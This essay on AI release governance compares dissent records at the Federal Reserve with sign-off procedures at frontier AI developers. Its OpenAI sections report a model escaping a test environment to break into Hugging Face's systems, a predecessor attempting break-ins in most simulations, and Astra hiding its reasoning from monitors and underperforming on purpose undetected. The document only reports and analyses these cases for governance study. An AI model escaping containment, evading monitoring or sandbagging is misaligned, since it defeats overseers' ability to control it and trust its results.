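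High hidden dissent tended to precede better growth than forecasters expected. Professional forecasters underestimated subsequent growth by an average of 0.5 percentage points when the score was above its median, and overestimated it by 0.7 points when the score was below. Ortiz and Rodrigo suggest that the disagreement reflects a reading of the economy that differs from the one in the public data, but they do not claim to know why it helps predict growth.

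Several of their other tests failed:

- They predicted that hidden dissent would help most during crises and turning points. The gain was 3.7 percent in those periods and 5.3 percent in the rest, although the difference could easily be chance.
- They repeated the exercise for inflation, and the index did not help.
- They tried a simpler measure, the share of paragraphs in the minutes that attribute different views to different groups. It appeared to help at first, but most of the gain disappeared when they adjusted the underlying model.
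- They scored what participants actually said, using the transcripts, and this made the forecasts worse. Over the same 41 forecasts, the score from the minutes reduced the error by 3.8 percent.
- They restricted the influence of hidden dissent as heavily as that of the 123 public series, and the gain fell from 4.1 percent to almost nothing.

The last of these looks the most damaging, but Ortiz and Rodrigo have a reasonable answer. They had chosen the restriction to keep 123 overlapping series under control. When it is applied to a single measure, it removes nearly all of that measure's influence, whatever its value. In simpler models with no restrictions, the gain in the middle of the range was about the same as before.

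The small amount of data is a bigger worry. Because the forecast periods overlap, the 70 forecasts contain only about as much information as 20 independent ones. After an adjustment for the number of measures tried, the main result is only just statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. It is also unclear whether investors treat the index as news. Tsang and Yang found that share prices fell and ten-year bond yields rose in the days after minutes with high scores, but Ortiz and Rodrigo found almost no movement in two-year yields on the day of release.

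### Keeping a summary as well as the votes

The strongest reason for a developer to keep a written summary is that people without a vote disagree too. This follows from Meade's counts alone. The forecasting result adds some support, since recorded discussion helped to predict growth and the share of dissenting votes did not.

The minutes did better than the transcripts, which is odd because Tsang and Yang trained the minutes model to reproduce the transcript scores. Ortiz and Rodrigo think the committee picks out the informative part of its discussion when it writes the minutes. If so, a developer might get much of the benefit from a careful summary without keeping a full transcript. But with only 41 forecasts, the minutes' better result could also be luck.

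There are good reasons to doubt that the forecasting result carries over to safety judgements. A group deciding whether to release a model is mostly worried about unlikely but very bad outcomes, and hidden dissent did not improve the forecast at the 5th percentile, the worst outcomes Ortiz and Rodrigo looked at. At the lower end, it improved the forecast only around the 20th and 25th percentiles, and only in the model that already included both the public data and financial conditions.

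Disagreement would also be hard to interpret. Economists needed decades of data to find that more argument within the FOMC signalled better growth than forecasters expected, and nobody would have guessed this from first principles. Recorded disagreement about a release might mean that the model is dangerous, that the tests were poor, or that the reviewers examined the evidence unusually carefully. A developer would have few past releases to compare.

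Disagreement over interest rates is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can place most positions on a single scale and measure how far each member was from the decision. Reviewers of an AI model may disagree about questions that don't fit on a single scale, such as whether a test was adequate, whether a safeguard will hold, or whether to release the model to a smaller group first. A developer that wanted to know how much disagreement its approvals left out would have to ask each reviewer for their preferred option before the decider announced a choice.

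## How frontier developers sign off a release today, and what disagreement they write down

None of the large AI developers publishes a vote on its releases, and most have not said whether their reviewers vote at all. In their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models, developers describe tests and thresholds in detail but say much less about who decides. Where they do explain this, executives nearly always make the decision. OpenAI describes its sign-off group most fully, and Anthropic has done the most to publish criticism of its own safety arguments.

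### How a release moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too.

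The sign-off group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. A release goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a Capabilities Report, which includes anything that should affect how it interprets the results.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it is unsure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers.
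3. Staff set out the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, the evidence that the protections work, and the risk that remains.
4. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and suggests what would make the release acceptable.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts or rejects the recommendation.

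The SAG mostly advises, but it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This matters because OpenAI often updates its models, and an update outside the framework skips the later steps. A reviewer who thinks a supposedly minor update is dangerous would need to object when coverage is being decided.

The chief executive or a designee also appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and the same executive decides whether to reappoint them. A member who opposes a launch may therefore need the person they opposed to renew their seat a few months later, a pressure that a Federal Reserve governor serving a full term does not face.

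The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". If most members wanted to delay a release and the chair did not, the group's official position could still be to go ahead. The framework also allows OpenAI's leadership to decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" a release by never finishing its review. But this also allows a release to be valid under OpenAI's rules without any advice from the people who are supposed to review it.

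### What OpenAI writes down

OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives, along with the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its test results and reasons for releasing the model.

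These commitments are useful, and the employee summary has no close equivalent at the Fed, but they concern the position of the group or the company. The framework neither requires nor forbids recording what individual members thought. The SAG may well keep detailed notes of its disagreements, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

The framework also does not require OpenAI to tell the public when the chief executive rejects the SAG's advice. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it must publicly acknowledge this and keep them stricter than the other developer's. The company could similarly promise to disclose when it overrules its reviewers, without naming them.

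Under the framework, the SAG should also make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. This probably turns many objections into conditions. Someone who begins by opposing a release may end up supporting it with a smaller group of users or a stricter filter. That can be a good outcome, but a record of only the final recommendation would leave out the original objection, so nobody could later check whether the condition dealt with it.

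Reviewers' doubts fit more naturally in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Under it, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting a model's remaining risks, drawing on the SAG's recommendations and, where available, outside experts. The justification must include "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold".

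Suppose a reviewer supports a release only because nobody has found a reliable way around the model's filters. The company could record that as a condition, which would serve as a reservation and help staff know what to watch for after launch. But under the framework, the company gives its own justification, so the written version could omit the reviewer's name and how strong the doubt was.

The May 2026 document leaves the earlier sign-off procedure in place and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. It adds that the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee these risks for EU purposes.

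### What happened to the Preparedness team

The people who prepare the evidence influence OpenAI's release decisions before its Safety Advisory Group meets. The Preparedness team did much of this work, assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July.

OpenAI denies this. In a reply added to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), a spokesperson said that the team still exists and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. In both accounts, senior staff are responsible for separate areas of risk, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team.

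According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the change as a "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Safety staff who work alongside the people building a model may find problems earlier and have more chance to fix them. But they may find it harder to oppose a launch that their closest colleagues have spent months preparing.

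Constantin raised a different worry, that no single team now sees all the risks together. OpenAI's reply partly answers this, because Jain sees them together. Nothing in OpenAI's statement suggests that the SAG's formal powers changed, but a specialist's doubt may now have to pass through a research leader and then the head of safety before it reaches the SAG. Both have reason to summarise, and the FOMC's experience suggests that minority views are easily lost in summaries.

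OpenAI is also changing its framework. On 18 August, it announced that the framework no longer suited the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It does not seem to have published a replacement, and in September it was still using the existing thresholds.

One reason for the rewrite was an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20 percent to the computing required. Anyone who had asked for this earlier would have been proposing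 a large expense based on a hunch. OpenAI has not said whether anyone did, or what answer they got.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's procedure faced its most demanding public test two weeks later. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, announced that the company's new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level in any category. Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it took control of a computer through a hardened web browser. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough for release and launched the model on 3 September.

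The 2025 framework had not specified what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. A careful reviewer, even one who thought Astra safe, could have disputed whether this amounted to the halt that the framework describes.

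The test results left room for disagreement too:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. This is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and OpenAI was relying on other protections to catch those.
- In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.
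- Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected.

The last result appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model. This result makes the second one somewhat harder to interpret, because a model that never misbehaves in a test is less reassuring if it is also better at hiding what it is doing. But most of the evidence that Astra could evade monitoring came from tests in which OpenAI had instructed it to try, and the model was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. One reviewer might reasonably have accepted this evidence, while another might have asked for another month of testing.

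OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that counted against its own release. But neither post mentions the SAG, and both present every conclusion as the company's. Readers learn that OpenAI released the model despite the monitoring problem, but not whether the decision was easy or whether someone with access to all the evidence thought it was wrong. A statement like the FOMC's would at least have given the number of people who voted against the release.

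### The board committee's untested power

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit in the company's structure. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the committee can review release decisions and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse a decision or require a different one. This oversight is the strongest check in the procedure and the closest thing at OpenAI to the independence of a Federal Reserve governor, because the chief executive's decision is not final.

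OpenAI has not announced any case in which the board reversed a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever done so. The delay to Astra does not show whether it has, because OpenAI describes that delay as the company's own choice and does not mention the committee. The directors might have insisted on the delay, agreed with it, or heard about it afterwards.

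The clearest test of the board's authority came in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dismissal did not concern a particular model, the board has changed since then, and stopping one release is a much smaller step than removing the chief executive. But the episode is a reason to doubt that a board could easily use a formal power to overrule management on a launch that employees and investors wanted.

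The committee's power also depends on what it is told, and the framework does not guarantee that a SAG member's objection will reach it. The committee has a right to ask for information, but a director who received only the SAG's recommendation, decided by a chair the chief executive had appointed, might see no reason to ask for more.

### OpenAI's written case against a training run

OpenAI has proposed something much closer to a dissent record, but for training models rather than releasing them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documents should be required before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at a task. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that aviation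 and nuclear power companies use.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. After the training team writes the case, another member of staff writes a report against it, looking for weaknesses in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. The Safety and Security Committee can also see the documents.

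This arrangement produces a written objection and reply before the decision, which the published release procedure does not. It also assigns an employee to find fault, so that person is less likely to look disloyal for doing so, and the company gets a written challenge even when nobody would have volunteered one.

But an assigned critic isn't quite a dissenter. When Hammack votes against holding interest rates, everyone knows she would have made a different decision. A reader of an assigned critique can't tell whether its author thinks the run should stop or is just doing the job well. Leaders may also learn to treat the opposing report as a formality if every safety case comes with one. OpenAI could avoid some of this by asking the critic to say at the end whether they personally would go ahead.

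More surprisingly, the head of safety can apparently stop a training run but, under the 2025 framework, cannot veto the release of the resulting model. There is some logic to this, since the Hugging Face incident involved a model that OpenAI had not released, but a release puts the model in front of far more people. According to 卜, OpenAI was still introducing the guidelines internally and expected them to change, so it is too early to know how often anyone will use a veto or whether the company will extend vetoes to releases.

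### Anthropic: comments that travel with the report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 as of late 2026) relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and its measures against them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. The report and internal feedback then go to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the board.

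That last step addresses a weakness in OpenAI's procedure. If an employee thinks a Risk Report is too optimistic, the people who oversee the chief executive should receive the criticism along with the report, without having to know about the disagreement already and ask for it. How much this helps depends on what counts as feedback. Directors would learn much more from a complete set of signed comments than from management's one-paragraph summary.

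Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model and shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The ordinary procedure did not require the board to approve each release, but the board did have to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the Trust.

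A Risk Report also differs from a release sign-off because it can cover several models and come out on its own schedule. Someone might agree with everything in the report and still oppose the next launch, perhaps because the safeguards for that model need another month of work. Feedback on the report might not include that objection.

### Disagreement that Anthropic has published

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might deliberately undermine the work of the people using it. Anthropic mainly assessed Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk very low but not completely negligible. It published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments, and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

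Both reviews had reservations about parts of the reasoning but broadly accepted the conclusion, so neither was a dissent. METR listed its criticisms under the heading "areas of disagreement". Readers can still learn more about disagreement from these reviews than they usually can from the Fed's minutes, because they can see who made each criticism and compare it with the passage it was about.

The reviews were much less useful as a check on the release. Anthropic published them about five months after it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so readers could use them to judge the company's methods but not to influence the decision to release the model. The internal review was also published under a team's name, so if its members disagreed, they must have settled on a common text or left the disagreement out.

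We can also learn little from the pilot about how Anthropic would treat a real dissent, because the reviewers accepted the company's conclusion. It is easier to publish criticism from reviewers who accept your conclusion than to publish a review that calls the risk unacceptable.

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 contains a review by Claude, the company's own AI model. Claude can read a long report quickly, and because it has no salary or shares to lose, it might raise points that employees would hesitate to make. But Anthropic trained Claude and presumably decided what material to give it. If the report overlooks a flaw in how Claude behaves, Claude's review could easily overlook it too. Claude's agreement should therefore count for very little, though its criticisms may be worth reading on their merits. The review cannot replace a record of what the human reviewers thought.

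### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to letting a committee decide on a release. Under its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, the company can make a model that has reached a critical level of a dangerous capability generally available only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework mentions several internal councils that can approve the company's plans, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. A September 2025 revision extended safety case reviews to some large internal deployments.

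So a council at Google may have the power to decide, which OpenAI's SAG does not. But the framework does not explain how a council reaches its decision. It could vote, seek consensus, or leave the matter to its chair. A formal power to approve is also weak evidence of independence if the members are executives of the same company.

The other three companies have published less about their reviewers. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the test results and a recommendation, then make the final decision. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework from the same month, research and product teams review the remaining risk, with specialists from other fields if needed. A leadership team can then approve the model, ask for more testing or require better safeguards. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August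 2025 has "risk owners", each responsible for a particular danger, but does not describe a comparable group that reviews a release.

An xAI risk owner might be well placed to object, since everyone would know who was responsible for the risk, but might also be reluctant to, because a serious remaining risk could look like their own failure. At Microsoft and Meta, the reviewers' recommendation goes to executives, and the frameworks do not make clear whether a minority view would go with it.

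### The developers beside the FOMC

The table compares these procedures with the FOMC's. "No" means that the published procedure gives the power to someone else or works differently. "Not disclosed" means that the developer may follow the practice internally but has not described it in the documents discussed here. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe their 2025 frameworks.

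| Body | Do reviewers have a binding vote? | Are individual positions on record? | Whose reasons are on record? | Who reads them? | How long is the lag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOMC | Yes, twelve members vote | Yes, by name for votes; other views mostly without names until the transcript | The committee's, with a clause on each dissent | The public and Congress | Same day for votes, three weeks for minutes, about five years for transcripts |
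| OpenAI | No, the SAG advises and the chief executive or a designee decides | Not disclosed | The SAG's internally, the company's in public | Leadership; staff can request a summary; the board committee can demand reports | At launch for the company's reasons; no date for publishing the SAG's |
| Anthropic | No, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports | Not disclosed for individuals; a named team and METR in the 2025 pilot | The company's, with internal feedback | The board and the Trust; the public for some reviews | About five months after release in the 2025 pilot |
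| Google DeepMind | A governance body approves; voting rules not disclosed | Not disclosed | The safety case; any minority reasons not disclosed | The governance body | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | No, executives or their delegates decide | Not disclosed | The recommendation to executives | The executives responsible for AI governance | Not disclosed |
| Meta | No, a leadership team decides; its voting rules are not disclosed | Not disclosed | The risk assessment; any minority reasons not disclosed | The leadership team | Not disclosed |
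| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

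## Choosing who may object when members are employees

For most of the FOMC's history, Reserve Bank presidents have been more willing to dissent than governors. The difference gives some idea of which protections matter in practice. A developer needs to know this when choosing who may object to a release, because its reviewers start with very few protections.

### Protections at the Fed and at a developer

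| | Fed governor | Reserve Bank president | Employee in a sign-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The US President, with the Senate's consent | The bank's directors, with the Board of Governors' approval | An executive (the chief executive or a designee at OpenAI) |
| Term | Fourteen years, with no second full term | Five years, renewable | One year at OpenAI, renewable |
| Grounds for removal | "Cause", after notice and a chance to reply | The Board can remove a president but must give its reason in writing | Any lawful reason, for most US employees |
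| Pay | Congress sets the salary | The bank's directors set the salary, with the Board's approval | Salary and usually shares in the company |
| Staff | Shares the Board's economists with the chair | Has a separate research staff | Usually relies on the company's test teams |
| Standing outside | Holds a public office | Runs a regional bank | Has a job title, which goes with the job |

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A company can promise more protection in a contract, and Google DeepMind's staff in London have somewhat more under British law.

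Reserve Bank presidents tend to stay longer than governors, although governors have more formal protection, with terms almost three times as long and stricter rules on removal. Kohn (2008), then the Fed's vice chairman, noted in *Expertise and Macroeconomic Policy* that a president could serve until the age of 65 or for at least ten years.

### Why presidents dissent more than governors

The St. Louis Fed counts 421 dissents between 1936 and 2016 that were clearly for tighter or easier policy. Presidents cast 54 percent of them, although they have only five of the twelve votes. That is about 45 dissents for each president's seat and 28 for each governor's. Leaving out the chair, who is a governor and almost never dissents, raises the governors' figure to about 32. Vacancies on the Board could explain some of the remaining gap, but they could explain all of it only if governors' seats had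 been empty about 30 percent of the time.

Kohn suggests that staff and distance are part of the reason presidents dissent more than governors. A president arrives with economists who have spent weeks helping to prepare an alternative view. Governors share a staff and a building with the chairman, so they and the chairman have more chances to influence each other. This seems plausible, and it fits the fact that presidents dissent more despite having weaker legal protection. A reviewer at an AI company is in the governor's position or worse. If the only people who can test the model work for the executive who wants to release it, a reviewer with a doubt can't easily gather evidence for it.

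Having more staff does not explain the direction of the dissents, though. If that were the only reason presidents dissented more, they should have dissented more in both directions, but governors cast more than three times as many dissents for easier policy as presidents did. How members are chosen probably affects which objections the committee hears. A developer that drew all its reviewers from one team would likely get one kind of objection, however well it protected them.

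Legal protection does not guarantee dissent either, since Gioino names only two dissents by governors between 1995 and 2024. Habit seems to matter a great deal. In 1998 remarks collected in Wrightson ICAP's *Dissenting Votes*, the Fed governor Laurence Meyer described a tradition of seeking consensus, under which more than two dissents at a meeting were rare. Michael Moskow, then president of the Chicago Fed, attributed the preference for unity to the Fed's culture and noted that five-to-four votes were not unusual at the Bank of England.

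Other presidents saw dissent as part of the job. William Poole of the St. Louis Fed called it "my obligation under the Federal Reserve Act to dissent" when he strongly believed another policy would be better. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed, in remarks collected in Wrightson ICAP's *value of dissents*, said dissenting was not "some awful negative thing", as it might be in politics. Members who think of dissent this way need less courage to do it, and colleagues who see them dissent need less courage to do the same.

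Appointments can weaken this independence without any change in the law. According to a Mercatus Center paper, the Board of Governors used to review a candidate for Reserve Bank president at the end of a search, but now helps to run the search from the start. It sees early lists of prospects and suggests names, so it can steer a bank towards people it favours. Lacker (2024), a former president of the Richmond Fed, suspects that changes like this were meant to limit the political damage from public disagreement, and thinks the Board should consider accepting that damage. Nobody dissented in 2021, even as inflation rose sharply. It is hard to know whether different presidents would have objected, but an executive who picks every reviewer can prevent dissent without punishing anyone.

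The number of dissents is a poor measure of independence, because a vote against the chair can be a vote for what a more powerful person wants. Governors cast 11 of the 21 dissents since the start of 2025, and nine of those 11 were for lower interest rates, which President Trump wanted. Three Trump appointees, Bowman, Christopher Waller and Miran, cast those nine. They may well have been sincere, and Waller and Bowman already had long terms. Similarly, a reviewer at a developer who objected that the safeguards were too strict might be opposing the rest of the sign-off group but pleasing the chief executive.

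### How far the law protects Lisa Cook

Cook's case shows roughly how far legal protection extends. In August 2025, Trump announced that he was firing her over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Board, which she denies. Her term runs until 2038, and no president had previously tried to fire a governor in the Fed's 111 years. She sued, and a district court ordered that she keep her seat during the lawsuit. The Supreme Court left that order in place in *Trump v. Cook* (June 2026).

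The five-to-four ruling was narrow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that a governor must receive notice and a chance to answer before the president can remove her. The majority said "cause" requires a substantial reason, judged partly by how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. It did not fully define the term or decide whether the president has cause to fire Cook.

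So the White House started again in August, when it told Cook that the president was considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October Trump set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are all officials in his administration, including Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser. In November the Justice Department and Cook's lawyers jointly asked a judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

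The White House has scheduled a hearing for Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook on 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made. The panel has threatened to hold her absence against her. As of early December 2026, she still has her seat, and no court has issued a final ruling on whether there is cause to remove her.

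The law has therefore kept Cook in office, but she has still faced more than a year of litigation and public accusations. Her October dissent, less than three weeks after Trump created the committee, took some independence. But the president was already trying to fire her, so another vote he disliked may not have added much to her risk. A colleague whose job was not yet under threat might have had more to lose by dissenting.

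The ruling is also relevant to employees, because most people who review releases at American AI companies are employed at will. According to the official summary of the decision, the government's position would in effect have turned a governor's protection into "at-will employment", and if any alleged misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, a governor would surely think about that when deciding "what to say and how to vote".

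A government body could not easily offer members better protection against dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president must generally be able to remove the heads of federal agencies at will, and the Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception so far. A new federal commission on AI releases would probably not qualify, because the Court based the exception on the history of America's early national banks. A private company, by contrast, can write protection against dismissal into a contract if its board wants to.

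### What an employee stands to gain or lose

An employee's most obvious reason to want a release to go ahead is the shares they hold. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Investors had valued the company at $300 billion that spring. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1.5 million at the earlier price would have been worth $2.5 million at the later one. No single model accounts for that rise, but employees could reasonably expect successful launches to increase the value of their shares.

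Employees of private companies often cannot sell all their shares when the company offers to buy them. The Information reported in 2025 that Anthropic was offering to buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, but only up to 20 percent of each person's holding and at most $2 million. Someone who sold the maximum still had at least four-fifths of their shares, whose value depended on the company's future. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Meta can sell vested shares on the stock market, and one AI model probably affects the price of those shares less than it would affect Anthropic's.

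Owning shares doesn't always give a member a reason to support a launch. A release that caused a disaster could ruin the developer, and a member who could not sell their shares for years would have a reason to prevent that. But most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, and the share price would not reflect that harm.

Shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested shares, and it dropped the terms. Employees who remember the episode may still wonder what other terms their contracts contain.

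In the meeting, a reviewer probably thinks more about the people they work with than about money. The reviewer's manager may have promised the model by a set date, and will have a say in the reviewer's promotion. Others in the room may have worked on the launch for months. A reviewer who objects and turns out to be wrong has delayed all of them for nothing, and they will remember it at the next review.

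Some people instead have an incentive to object. A reputation for standing up to management can help someone who wants to work for a safety nonprofit or a regulator, and a reviewer can also object just to avoid blame if something goes wrong. If each release has an independent 10 percent chance of causing trouble, someone who objects to ten in a row has a 65 percent chance of being proved right at least once, even if they know nothing about the models. Readers of a dissent record would therefore need to see how often a person objected as well as which objections looked prescient.

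### A simple rule for when someone will object

These incentives fit into a rough rule. A member objects if

p × V + q × R > C

Here p is the chance that the objection changes the decision, and V is how much the member values that change. Similarly, q is the chance that events later prove the member right, and R is how much they value being proved right. C is the expected harm to the member from objecting, including strained relations and any greater risk of dismissal.

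Take some invented numbers. A reviewer thinks there is a 5 percent chance of changing the decision, which would be worth 100 units, and a 10 percent chance of later vindication, which would be worth 20:

0.05 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 7

The reviewer stays silent if the downside of objecting is 10 and speaks if it is 5. Nobody calculates this in a meeting, and someone like Poole, who felt obliged to dissent, may speak even when the downside outweighs the benefit. But the rule helps predict the effect of a change in procedure.

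The value of vindication depends partly on having a record. If nobody can later show who objected, the second term may fall to zero. The total is then 5, which no longer exceeds a cost of 5, so the reviewer stays silent. A dissent record can therefore encourage objections even if it doesn't change how the decider behaves, as long as it doesn't raise the cost of objecting by more than it raises the value.

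The rule also suggests that shares matter most for people with real power. Suppose that delaying the model would reduce the value of the reviewer's shares by 50 units, so that a successful objection is worth 50 to them instead of 100. With a 5 percent chance of success, this lowers the expected value of objecting by only 2.5. If the reviewer had a veto that worked half the time, it would lower it by 25. An adviser whom executives usually ignore therefore has little financial reason to fear winning the argument, but may still fear dismissal, which could mean losing a salary and all unvested shares.

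Kohn gives three reasons why FOMC members rarely dissent, and two of them fit the rule well. Members may think they will have more influence over time if they usually join the consensus, which adds to C. Howes and colleagues' finding that recent dissenters had less influence on later decisions suggests that the worry may be justified. Kohn also thinks that a member who turns out to be right expects the committee to come round before any serious harm is done. An objection today is then worth less, because waiting is cheap. That reasoning is weaker for an AI release, and it fails completely when the developer publishes the model's weights. (His remaining reason is that a series of close votes could make the public unsure about policy.)

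### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides' accounts.

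The researchers think the company put its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was part of the job and that nobody had explained further. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

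OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not describe the violations further. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is more accurate. A company can have a legitimate complaint about how someone handled confidential information, and can also enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Neither side says that the three were fired for opposing a particular release, so the case is not direct evidence of what happens to someone who does.

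The dismissals may still affect whether others object. In their letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had chilled a culture of speaking freely and disagreeing openly about safety. They had just lost their jobs and were hardly neutral, but a small change in what people believe is enough to produce the effect they describe. Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example would lose 500 units if dismissed, and thinks an objection adds 1 percentage point to the chance of dismissal. The expected loss from objecting is 5 units, and the reviewer speaks. If the news raises that estimate to 2 points, the expected loss is 10 units and the reviewer stays silent. This would happen even if OpenAI's account were entirely correct, provided that colleagues doubted it.

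Cook's case differs mostly in procedure. She knows the charge against her and has a right to answer it before she loses her seat, and a court can check whether the president followed the rules. Korbak describes getting a one-line reason. If OpenAI had been required to put the charge and the reply before its board, the three might still have lost their jobs, but their colleagues would have had better grounds for believing the reason OpenAI gave.

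### Ways to protect a member, and what they cost

The easiest remedy is probably to let only the board remove someone from the sign-off group. The ruling in *Trump v. Cook* offers a modest standard for removal: some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond, and a deadline for responding. The exchange can take place on paper. To offer much protection, the rule must also cover dismissal from the company, since a reviewer who is fired loses their place in the group too. The rule would draw directors into personnel disputes, and they would hear most of the facts from the managers who wanted the person gone. It would also do little to prevent a manager from no longer promoting the reviewer.

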